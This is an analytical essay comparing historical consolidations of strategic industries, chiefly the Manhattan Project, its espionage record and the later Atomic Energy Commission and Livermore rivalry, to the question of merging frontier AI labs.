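# What past consolidations of strategic industries teach about merging AI labs

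## Five ways of pooling a strategic industry, and what to measure

Industrial consolidation puts separate organizations, or some part of their work, under common direction. Governments have often promoted it in industries they regard as strategic, usually because defense or economic independence depends on them. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War through a single secret project, and reached the moon in the 1960s through an agency that directed many private contractors. European governments brought their aircraft makers together in Airbus. American chipmakers pooled research in a consortium, SEMATECH, and after the Cold War the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge. People now cite these episodes in debates about the future of artificial intelligence. What do they suggest would happen if governments or companies combined the leading AI developers?

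Those developers are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In December 2026 the leading ones in the West are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) described their chief executives as the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists recent models from all three labs. OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, just after firing its chief executive, according to *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (Palazzolo), though it is unclear whether serious talks followed. A year later a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes that phrase as one sign of how common the nuclear comparison has become in Washington.

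A merged project, meaning a single organization that takes over frontier AI development from several labs, would combine their data centers, model weights, algorithmic secrets and employees. The data centers supply compute, meaning chips and computing time, which is needed to train a model and again each time the model is used. During training, software runs through huge quantities of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs better. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. Nobody can carry off a data center, but a thief can copy the weights, and employees can resign. A rival who steals nothing can still learn from a finished model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

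### What each case joined

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI can mean different things. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list three ways the US government might create a national project: nationalizing the existing developers, setting up its own project, or entering a public-private partnership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to own the companies, which need not mean merging them. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketches a new civilian body modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

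Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a less obvious route: without buying any labs, a government could take up so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) It would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

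The historical cases differ just as much. The table sorts them by what came together.

| Case | What it joined | Form | Did it combine existing competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Scientists, new laboratories and new plants | State monopoly | No, apart from a junior British partner |
| Apollo | The work of many contractors | State agency directing separate firms | No |
| Airbus | The airliner work of several national manufacturers | Multinational partnership, later one company | Yes |
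| SEMATECH | Some research on making chips | Research consortium | Only in part of their research |
| US defense mergers | Whole companies | Private mergers with government encouragement | Yes |

The government had to build an atomic industry for the Manhattan Project because there was none to consolidate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, around 80 percent of the money went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the explosive material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the scientific center. The project came closest to absorbing a competitor when Britain, which had started a concerted bomb program before anyone else, paused its own work and moved its experts across the Atlantic. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes Britain as a junior partner in the joint effort. Britain was an ally short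 of wartime resources, so its position was very different from that of a company with shareholders and a competing product.

In Apollo, the state supplied the goal, the money and the coordination. NASA, the US space agency, relied on prime contractors, firms that contract directly with the government for a whole system and hire subcontractors for its parts. These contractors stayed separate companies and could bid against each other for the next job. SEMATECH, a research consortium, was looser still. Its members were rival firms that shared some research and worked together on manufacturing methods, but stayed separate companies and kept competing for customers.

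That leaves Airbus and the American defense industry as the two cases in which former competitors combined their businesses. Airbus spent decades as a partnership whose members kept their own owners and national governments before it became a single company. American defense firms bought each other outright, and the Pentagon stayed outside as the customer. Both cases are much less famous than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but they bear more directly on what happens when rivals have to choose one product line, one set of managers and one place to work.

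The distinction matters for AI because the industry already exists. Zaidi and Dafoe list private-sector involvement first among the differences between AI and early nuclear technology. They point out that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and will probably continue to whatever governments do. A government that founded its own laboratory would be following the Manhattan Project in form, but several frontier labs would still be operating alongside it.

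### Four outcomes to compare

Four outcomes can be followed through all five cases: security, cost, innovation and political capture.

Security can mean secrecy, which is keeping the project's knowledge from rivals. It can also mean reliable supply, which is still being able to get the product after a factory fails, a supplier goes bankrupt or a war begins. A merger can improve secrecy but damage supply, since it may leave fewer sites to guard and fewer alternative producers when one fails. Secrecy also makes it harder for workers to catch each other's mistakes, because under compartmentalization, the usual wartime method, each worker learns only the secrets their own task requires.

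Having fewer organizations doesn't guarantee better secrecy either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merged project would have fewer security systems to breach and more money to defend them, but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. The useful historical evidence on secrecy is therefore what leaked, who received it and how much time it saved them. For supply, it is how many producers were left after consolidation and whether production survived a fall in demand.

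A project's dollar cost is easy to confuse with its size relative to the economy. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*, using Congressional Research Service figures, puts annual spending in 2008 dollars at about $4.4 billion for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion for Apollo. In its peak years, each took about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produced. Barnett and Scher say about half a percent. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) gives a far smaller peak for the bomb, about 0.05 percent. That looks like a slip, because Ord also reports spending of $1.8 billion over the program's last three years, when the US economy produced a little over $200 billion a year. The average share was therefore nearly 0.3 percent, and the peak was higher.

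Even the right total would not show whether consolidation made the product cheaper or more expensive. Measuring that requires the prices of comparable products before and after, the cost overruns, and the contract terms. A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the buyer bears any overrun, while a fixed-price contract sets the price in advance and leaves overruns with the supplier. A merger of sellers tends to raise prices in an ordinary market, but a sole buyer, or monopsony, can hold prices down even when there are few sellers. The government was close to being the sole buyer of bombers and moon rockets. Frontier labs sell to companies and individuals all over the world, so a merged project that kept those customers would have much more room to raise prices.

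Innovation should also be split into two measures, one for reaching a target that someone has already defined and one for finding things that nobody asked for. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were very good at the first. Both served "a single, government 'customer'" and did not depend on widespread adoption by firms and individuals, according to a 2010 paper in *Research Policy* quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* A general-purpose technology depends on that kind of adoption.

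A single owner can pursue several approaches at once. Ord describes how the American bomb program tried several methods of separating uranium in parallel and developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb side by side, finishing them within three days of each other. It could do this because it had the money and a strict timetable. For each case, we should therefore look at how many lines of work survived the merger and whether anyone outside could still try what the insiders had rejected.

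Political capture occurs when suppliers, their overseers and legislators with local interests steer policy toward keeping a program alive. Its signs include work spread across many voting districts and a program that outlasts its original purpose. Writers on AI often worry about a worse danger, concentration of power. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do net harm, because the merged project would have close ties to the government and no rival of similar ability, and a small group might use its AI to seize permanent control. In both capture and a coup, outsiders lose the ability to correct or stop a program, but the five cases offer plenty of evidence about capture and very little about coups.

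### What so few cases can show

Five cases are few, and historians disagree about them. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2016) argues that history almost never settles a policy question, because research keeps producing competing interpretations of the past and any two situations nearly always have more differences than similarities.

A harder problem is that no one can observe how the 1990s would have gone with the same defense budgets and no mergers. The nearest thing to an experiment is the atomic bomb, which, as Ord points out, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build. Comparing their programs shows which obstacles stopped which countries. Once the United States had made a major political commitment, it spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its program as in the three years before. The Soviet program lost priority when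 Germany invaded in 1941, and even after it revived in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The comparison is good evidence of the importance of money and political will, but it is almost no evidence about merging, because all five programs were state efforts and no country tried leaving the bomb to competing firms.

The sample is also skewed toward famous projects. People cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares them with the federal energy research of the 1970s, which was driven by two oil crises and had a much poorer reputation. Funding explains some of the difference, though how much depends on the measure. After the first oil shock, energy research received slightly under $3.4 billion a year in 2008 dollars, about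 three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's annual rate, but its funding never exceeded 0.1 percent of what was by then a much larger economy.

The later history of the Manhattan Project's research organization complicates the claim that the project succeeded because of its form. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the project's research under a 1946 law, and in 1975 a new energy research agency absorbed the commission and several energy programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. A direct descendant of the project thus took charge of federal energy research in the 1970s, the decade now used as the disappointing comparison. By then there was no war, and the results had to appeal to millions of buyers.

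Events outside the industry complicate the other cases too. The American defense mergers happened while military budgets were falling, so a later shortage of suppliers may have come from the mergers, from the cuts that prompted them, or from both. SEMATECH's members were trying to recover ground from Japanese competitors while trade policy and the world chip market were also changing, so it is hard to tell how much of any recovery was due to the consortium.

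Zaidi and Dafoe face the same difficulty in their study of early attempts to control the atom. They treat the episode as close to a single observation, since one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore put less weight on the outcome and more on the steps within the episode, such as how officials took in information and formed their beliefs. That approach suits industrial cases, because we can learn from whether a contractor had reason to control its costs, or how a spy got a design past the guards, even if the project as a whole is a poor parallel. Ord makes a similar point when he compares the history of the bomb to another traveler's account of a nearby land, rather than a map.

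*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it to borrow concepts, look for warnings, or show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, none of which requires a close match between nuclear weapons and AI. Differences between the two can also be informative, for example when they explain why a policy that worked for the bomb would fail for AI.

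An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, describes a method Richard Neustadt and Ernest May devised for government staff, which is to write down an analogy's similarities and differences before relying on it. Zaidi and Dafoe have already listed many of the differences between the bomb and AI. AI is in wide commercial use and costs less to enter. Its accident risks are harder to picture than an explosion. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops conferring an advantage.

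## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

For most of 1939 and 1940, American research on atomic energy consisted of small university projects funded mainly by foundations. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in late 1938 that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further atoms, they start a chain reaction, which could power an electricity plant or, if it ran fast enough, a bomb. Scientists took the idea to the Army and the Navy but got no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. President Roosevelt appointed the Uranium Committee in October 1939, after a letter from Albert Einstein about German research, and the first government grant, $6,000, followed in February. In *The Manhattan Project*, a history written for the same department, Gosling (2010) puts the program's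 total cost at about $2.2 billion.

### From committees to one command

Vannevar Bush, a science administrator with access to the White House, took over the uranium work in June 1940. He blocked further publication on uranium, and in 1941 he asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the research could affect the war. Two reviews disappointed him, the first because it put a bomb no earlier than 1945 and the second because it could promise no immediate applications. Then a draft report arrived from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists in Britain. The committee had calculated that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The American reviewers were right about the date, but the British had specific plans and were well regarded in Washington, and their report did more than the reviews to get the American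 program moving.

By May 1942 Bush's advisers had four ways of making bomb material and no clear favorite, so they recommended pushing all four toward production. This required building factories, a job for the Army Corps of Engineers. On August 13 the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first offices in New York.

Army control did not speed things up at first. Colonel James Marshall, the first commander, put off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army. Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had helped build the Pentagon, took charge of the whole project on September 17. Within two days he had moved to get the site and won the project a higher priority for scarce materials. The scientists and Army engineers were the same before and after, so much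 of the gain seems to have come from putting one person in charge of both.

Groves controlled the money, the sites, the timetable, security and the claims on scarce materials. Bomb design, until then spread over several universities, moved in spring 1943 to a single laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Manufacturing stayed with private firms. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman ran it, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The staff of Los Alamos were hired through a contract with the University of California. A map in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* marks several hundred sites, many at universities and contractors.

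DuPont had doubted that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, and it still resented charges that it had profiteered in the First World War. It took the job for its costs plus one dollar, promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered its patents to the government. A contract like that removes both the profit motive and any reason to economize. Gosling compares the whole project to a large construction company, which seems about right, because one buyer hired many suppliers that kept their own managers and engineers.

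### Four routes to bomb material

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up 0.7 percent. The two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight, so separating them requires exploiting that difference repeatedly.

Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more, so the two kinds land in different collectors. In 1940 a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley enlarged the machines, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge arranged dozens of them in loops called racetracks. Their magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute.

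In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Each pass enriches the gas only a little, so the plant repeats the step through a long cascade. The barrier had to resist corrosion and contain millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch, and for years nobody could make one good enough.

In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound fills the space between a hot upright pipe and a cold one around it. Molecules containing the lighter uranium isotope gather near the hot pipe and rise, and workers draw them off at the top.

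Making plutonium does not require separating uranium isotopes. A reactor (then called a pile) runs a slow chain reaction in natural uranium and turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first such reaction on December 2, 1942. The day before, Groves had told DuPont to start design and construction.

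Laboratories competed hard to have their methods chosen. In November 1942 the project dropped one of five methods, the high-speed centrifuge, after the test machines kept failing. It sent three of the other four, all but thermal diffusion, straight to full scale without pilot plants. Groves told the Chicago scientists that even a wrong decision was better than none. The consequences appeared a year later. The first Y-12 racetrack shut down in December 1943 when its magnet coils shorted out, the second was hardly better, and the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, still had no barrier. Planners had already reduced K-25's role from making finished bomb material to making partly enriched feed for Y-12.

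The project also benefited from Philip Abelson's work on thermal diffusion for the Navy, which Roosevelt had ordered the Army to exclude from the project. The Uranium Committee had passed over the method in 1940, and in 1942 Bush and his deputy James Conant judged it too slow, although Bush later encouraged the Navy to support it. Groves did not know how much progress Abelson had made until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation at Oak Ridge. The plant accounted for less than 1 percent of the project's total cost.

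By early 1945 the three uranium processes were working as a chain. The two diffusion plants supplied slightly enriched uranium, the first-stage racetracks supplied more, and the second-stage racetracks brought it to weapon grade. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and Hanford's plutonium went into the July test and the Nagasaki bomb.

This is the best evidence in the case for a rich central sponsor. The MAUD report, the most persuasive expert advice of 1941, had favored gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods. A government that followed it closely would have relied entirely on a plant that still had no working barrier in mid-1944, although the barrier might have been ready sooner if it had received all the money. But Abelson's plant is equally good evidence for leaving some group outside the central project. If the project had absorbed the Navy's laboratory in 1942, its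 leaders might well have ended work on a method they had just judged too slow.

DuPont's independence mattered too. Hanford's first reactor started up on September 27, 1944, and shut down the next day because the reaction produced a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. DuPont's engineers had built in extra fuel tubes over the objections of scientists who found the company too cautious, and using those tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. The company also took scientists' advice, as when it earlier gave up its own helium-cooled design for the Chicago scientists' water-cooled one.

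Los Alamos kept two lines of work going as well. The simplest bomb fires one piece of material into another, like a shell from a gun. In July 1944 the laboratory gave up on a plutonium gun because reactor plutonium contained an impurity that would have set it off too early. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a mass of plutonium inward from all sides. A few people had already been working on this method at low priority. Groves discouraged research that did not serve the immediate goal, so the project explored different methods only as ways to build the bomb.

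### What it cost and who worked on it

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes its figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The figures cover costs through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Component | Cost (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) | $512 | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant (Y-12) | $478 | 25% |
| Thermal diffusion plant (S-50) | $16 | 1% |
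| Other Oak Ridge costs | $183 | 10% |
| Hanford | $390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | $103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 | 100% |

The heavy water plants were a backup in case graphite failed as the material that slows neutrons in the reactors, but graphite worked. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that nearly three-quarters of the money went into building facilities rather than operating them, so most of the spending created a system for making bombs rather than the few bombs of 1945.

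The project ran far over budget. The Congressional Research Service gives an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending through 1944 was about $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much, according to a monthly table from the official history that a reader posted in a comment on Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. Spending peaked in 1944, at 0.4 percent of national output. The same table shows $939 million for that year and $281 million for 1946, so the Research Service's label of 1946 as the peak year looks like a mistake.

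Secrecy left almost nobody in a position to object, so Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department whatever money it requested for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. Secrecy also protected the work from legislators who might have wanted a plant in their own districts. We can therefore learn very little from the project about how a centralized program behaves when someone is overseeing its spending.

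Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 because so many construction workers quit and had to be replaced. At Hanford, about 20 percent of them left each month. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before August 1945, or one American in 250. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand at most.

### Germany and Japan

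The German and Japanese nuclear programs lacked central command, so they are a natural test of its value. German scientists worked on fission throughout the war, but their government never formed a coherent strategy, and Germany was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than in 1939. Japan built several cyclotrons, machines for studying the atomic nucleus, but could not keep the bomb a priority as shortages grew.

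Comparing the German and American programs is a poor test of consolidation because the German one stalled before Groves took command of the American one in September 1942. A note in the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that the German program had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond the laboratory. At that point the American effort was also scattered, with rival teams at Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and the University of Virginia. In one respect Germany had concentrated its research earlier, setting aside a large part of a leading Berlin institute for uranium in spring 1940. But it never turned the research into an industrial program, and Wellerstein thinks this mattered far more than whether its physicists fully understood chain reactions.

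Too many other things also differed between the two programs. Persecution had driven physicists such as Leo Szilard and Edward Teller out of Europe and eventually into the American program. Two oceans protected American factories. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the German-held Vemork plant in February 1943, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says set back the German program, though it was already failing by then. Britain is a useful comparison because it had a clear plan and able scientists but still could not pay for a bomb while fighting for survival. If Germany had appointed someone like Groves in 1942, he would still have had to find the labor, power and materials for a site like Oak Ridge in a country under attack.

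For most of the Manhattan Project, American leaders did not know that Germany had already dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. They learned how little Germany had achieved only when Alsos, a wartime intelligence mission, investigated the German program late in the war.

### Keeping the secret

Compartmentalization worked well on most employees. Many learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Groves could not apply the rule as strictly to the people designing the bomb. Oppenheimer wanted a laboratory that was isolated from the outside but let its scientists exchange ideas freely inside, and Groves agreed. This sped up the science, but it also meant that the most valuable knowledge was in the place with the fewest internal restrictions on sharing it.

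Secrecy also hindered the project. A purchasing system designed to hide Los Alamos delayed supplies to the laboratory, and excluding the Navy kept Groves from learning about a process he badly needed.

Counterintelligence grew along with the workforce. A small Protective Security Section handled it at first, and Army counterintelligence agents joined in February 1943, according to Tagg's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016). *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Major John Lansdale led the effort and combined visible guards with covert surveillance.

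The official security history counted more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports these figures and adds that most of the leaks seem to have been careless rather than deliberate. In 1943 agents investigated Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Such numbers show how hard the agents worked but not how well the secret held, because nobody opened the most important cases in time.

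No German or Japanese spy got inside the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union did far better, and its spying began before the Manhattan Project existed. Its agents in Britain reported talk of an atomic bomb in September 1941. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. Bush's ban on publication had hidden the results, but the lack of papers revealed that the research was being kept secret.

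Security officers caught some of the Soviet Union's sources at the university laboratories. They discovered approaches to Berkeley physicists in February 1943, put the scientists under surveillance and had some drafted into the Army to keep them away from sensitive work. In 1944 they removed another scientist at Berkeley and several suspects in Chicago. Four spies at Los Alamos escaped them for the whole of the war:

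- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had offered his services to Soviet intelligence in Britain in late 1941. He arrived with the British team, joined the theoretical division, worked on implosion and passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. The web history *Spies* says that he gave his courier sketches of the plutonium bomb.
- Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, handed over a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. His material was thinner than Fuchs's but helped to confirm it. Prosecutors never charged him.
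- David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on implosion, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.
- Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, came to public notice only in 2019, when declassified records revealed his part, as Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, reports in the laboratory's own magazine.

Four is a minimum, since the fourth name took more than seventy years to appear. Decoded Soviet cables also mention sources whom nobody has identified, including one who described gaseous diffusion in the summer of 1943 and a physicist who moved to Hanford that October.

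### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, using a design virtually identical to that of the American device tested in July 1945. Department of Energy historians, citing David Holloway and other scholars, estimate that espionage probably sped up the Soviet test by at least 12 to 18 months.

A year or more is a lot in an arms race, but it's modest compared with how much the spies delivered. The reason lies in the table of costs. Stolen drawings of the bomb did not supply the plutonium, so the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants, with a workforce that Wellerstein has seen put at about 600,000 people. The need to build factories protected the American lead more than security did, and an AI lab whose model weights were copied would not be protected to the same degree.

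American officials had tried to guess how long the lead would last. On June 1, 1945, executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide met the committee advising on atomic policy, which came away convinced that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one, in the bottom quarter of that range. Adding back the 12 to 18 months would make the gap more than five years. The executives' judgment of the industrial problem was therefore reasonable, but a policymaker who planned on the middle of their range would have expected the Soviet test more than two years too late.

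### Would several sites have leaked more?

A critic of centralization can point out that Los Alamos made the whole bomb design accessible to anyone who worked in the right building, so Fuchs did not need to assemble it from separate laboratories. Having several sources there also let Soviet intelligence compare their reports, even though Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know of each other's spying. The leaks that the Department of Energy describes from elsewhere seem less complete. One unknown source provided information on gaseous diffusion, and Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, who worked on the project's Canadian side, provided information on reactor work.

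One argument for a single bomb laboratory is that two or three competing ones would each have needed a complete design, and each would have had its own theorists, machinists and contacts for couriers. A rival power would have needed a leak from only one of them to build a bomb. The Soviets had sources nearly everywhere the work was done, at Berkeley, Chicago and Hanford and in Canada and Britain. Most were volunteers who acted from conviction rather than for money, and the department's historians doubt that anyone could have kept them all out. On this view, each extra laboratory would have given volunteers another opportunity to leak a complete design.

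I think the reply is stronger for duplicate laboratories than for divided ones. Splitting a single design among sites, so that none held all of it, might have kept the Soviet Union from learning some of what it did, but it would also have prevented the free discussion that Oppenheimer thought the work required. We can't tell from the record how much this would have delayed the bomb.

Fuchs's route to Los Alamos complicates the case for merging. He was already a Soviet source in Britain, and he reached the American design laboratory because Britain had folded its program into the larger American one. May and Pontecorvo also joined the project through the British effort. If Britain had been able to continue alone, Fuchs would still have passed on British research, but he probably would not have been present when the Americans worked out implosion.

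## The US government's atomic monopoly, 1946 to 1977

After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the government had to decide who would control the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and secrets. The War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. President Truman supported it at first, then privately changed his mind because it gave him little power to remove the officials in charge. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wrote a rival bill for civilian control. Truman signed McMahon's bill on August 1, 1946, as the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* recounts.

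### The act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Manhattan Project to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, whoever had made it, and every plant that could produce enough for a bomb. Companies could operate these plants under contract but could not own them. The law also barred commercial licenses for any activity that produced bomb material as a byproduct. Since uranium reactors make plutonium, no company could own a nuclear power station.

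Congress revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or bomb material, compensated the owners, and banned new patents of this kind. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the commission and could then apply for an award. Patents on civilian uses remained valid, but the commission could make their owners license them for a reasonable royalty.

The secrecy rules covered "restricted data", meaning all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission chose to release. This information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist worked it out alone, whereas most official secrets begin when someone classifies a document. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Representative Clare Boothe Luce told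 the House that many members disliked the bill's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without them.

The law also ended wartime sharing with Britain. It prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its rules on restricted data blocked the sharing of weapons information. This caused a substantial rift, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to work together, and few in Congress knew about the agreement. Britain restarted its own program, tested a bomb in October 1952 and regained full cooperation only in 1958. Its experience warns junior partners in a merged project that a later legislature can cut off access that wartime leaders promised.

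### A rival for Los Alamos

After the war, Los Alamos was the only laboratory that designed nuclear weapons in the United States, so anyone who disagreed with its director could not do that work anywhere else in the country. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer, wanted to replace the crude wartime bombs with better fission weapons. Edward Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse and can release far more energy. In *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, Meade (2018) reports that Bradbury asked Teller to stay and lead the theoretical work. Teller refused because Bradbury would not promise twelve fission tests a year or drop fission work for the hydrogen bomb. Bradbury later pointed out that the country had only two bulky, inefficient bombs in 1946, and that neglecting fission would have left it far behind over the next five years.

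Teller gained allies for building a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test of August 1949. Oppenheimer, who chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee of outside scientists, thought the growing stock of fission bombs was enough to defend the country. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, objected that a hydrogen bomb would kill too many innocent people. Truman sided with the bomb's supporters on January 31, 1950, and Los Alamos returned to six-day weeks.

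Lack of effort was not the only reason progress was still slow. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* identifies computing and tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen needed as fuel, as the two most obvious obstacles, and a second laboratory would have faced both. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in March 1951. That October the advisory committee recommended testing a thermonuclear device but still opposed further thermonuclear research, according to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020).

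Teller now campaigned for a separate laboratory with support from the Air Force. The leading opponents were Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman. In the traditional account, the commission was complacent and wanted to protect Los Alamos. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls that account partisan and incomplete, although Hacker was Livermore's historian. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that they changed their minds partly because Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley could supply a group of able young physicists and a site already in use. This suggests they had objected partly because of the cost of starting from nothing and the shortage of people.

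The site was available because the project there was failing. In 1950 Lawrence had persuaded the commission to build an accelerator sixty feet across at a disused naval air station in Livermore, California, as the first step toward a machine for producing bomb material. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium in the American West, and new reactors were expected to produce the material much more cheaply. The commission canceled the program in August 1952. By then it had agreed to use the site for weapons work, and the new laboratory opened in September with 123 people and a planned budget of $600,000.

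Livermore's first devices, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini in 1954, gave yields so far below expectations that observers called them fizzles. Bradbury, who directed the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, blamed work that was not detailed, patient or accurate enough. The failures barely slowed Livermore's growth. Even before its designs improved, it had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's. A private company with that record might have run out of money, but the government could keep funding Livermore while it learned.

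Livermore later designed the warhead for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, according to the laboratory's list of its designs. A submarine's missile has to be compact, so a smaller warhead was more useful to the Navy than another very large bomb. Hacker describes Livermore's designers as looking for ideas that Los Alamos had passed over or left unexplored. Sybil Francis's MIT thesis, *Warhead politics*, adds that an informal rule against duplication, military demand and congressional support for competition all helped shape each laboratory's work.

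The rivalry probably improved the weapons, though the usual example, the hydrogen bomb, is a poor one. Los Alamos built the device that exploded in November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. A Washington Monthly article reports historians' view that competition brought the bomb sooner, but at most the threat of a rival could have hurried the Los Alamos designers. Polaris is better evidence, as are the formal design competitions that, according to the National Academies, the laboratories routinely held in later decades. The rivalry could also mislead the laboratories, as when Livermore reviewers wrongly concluded at the end of the Cold War that a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, was unsafe.

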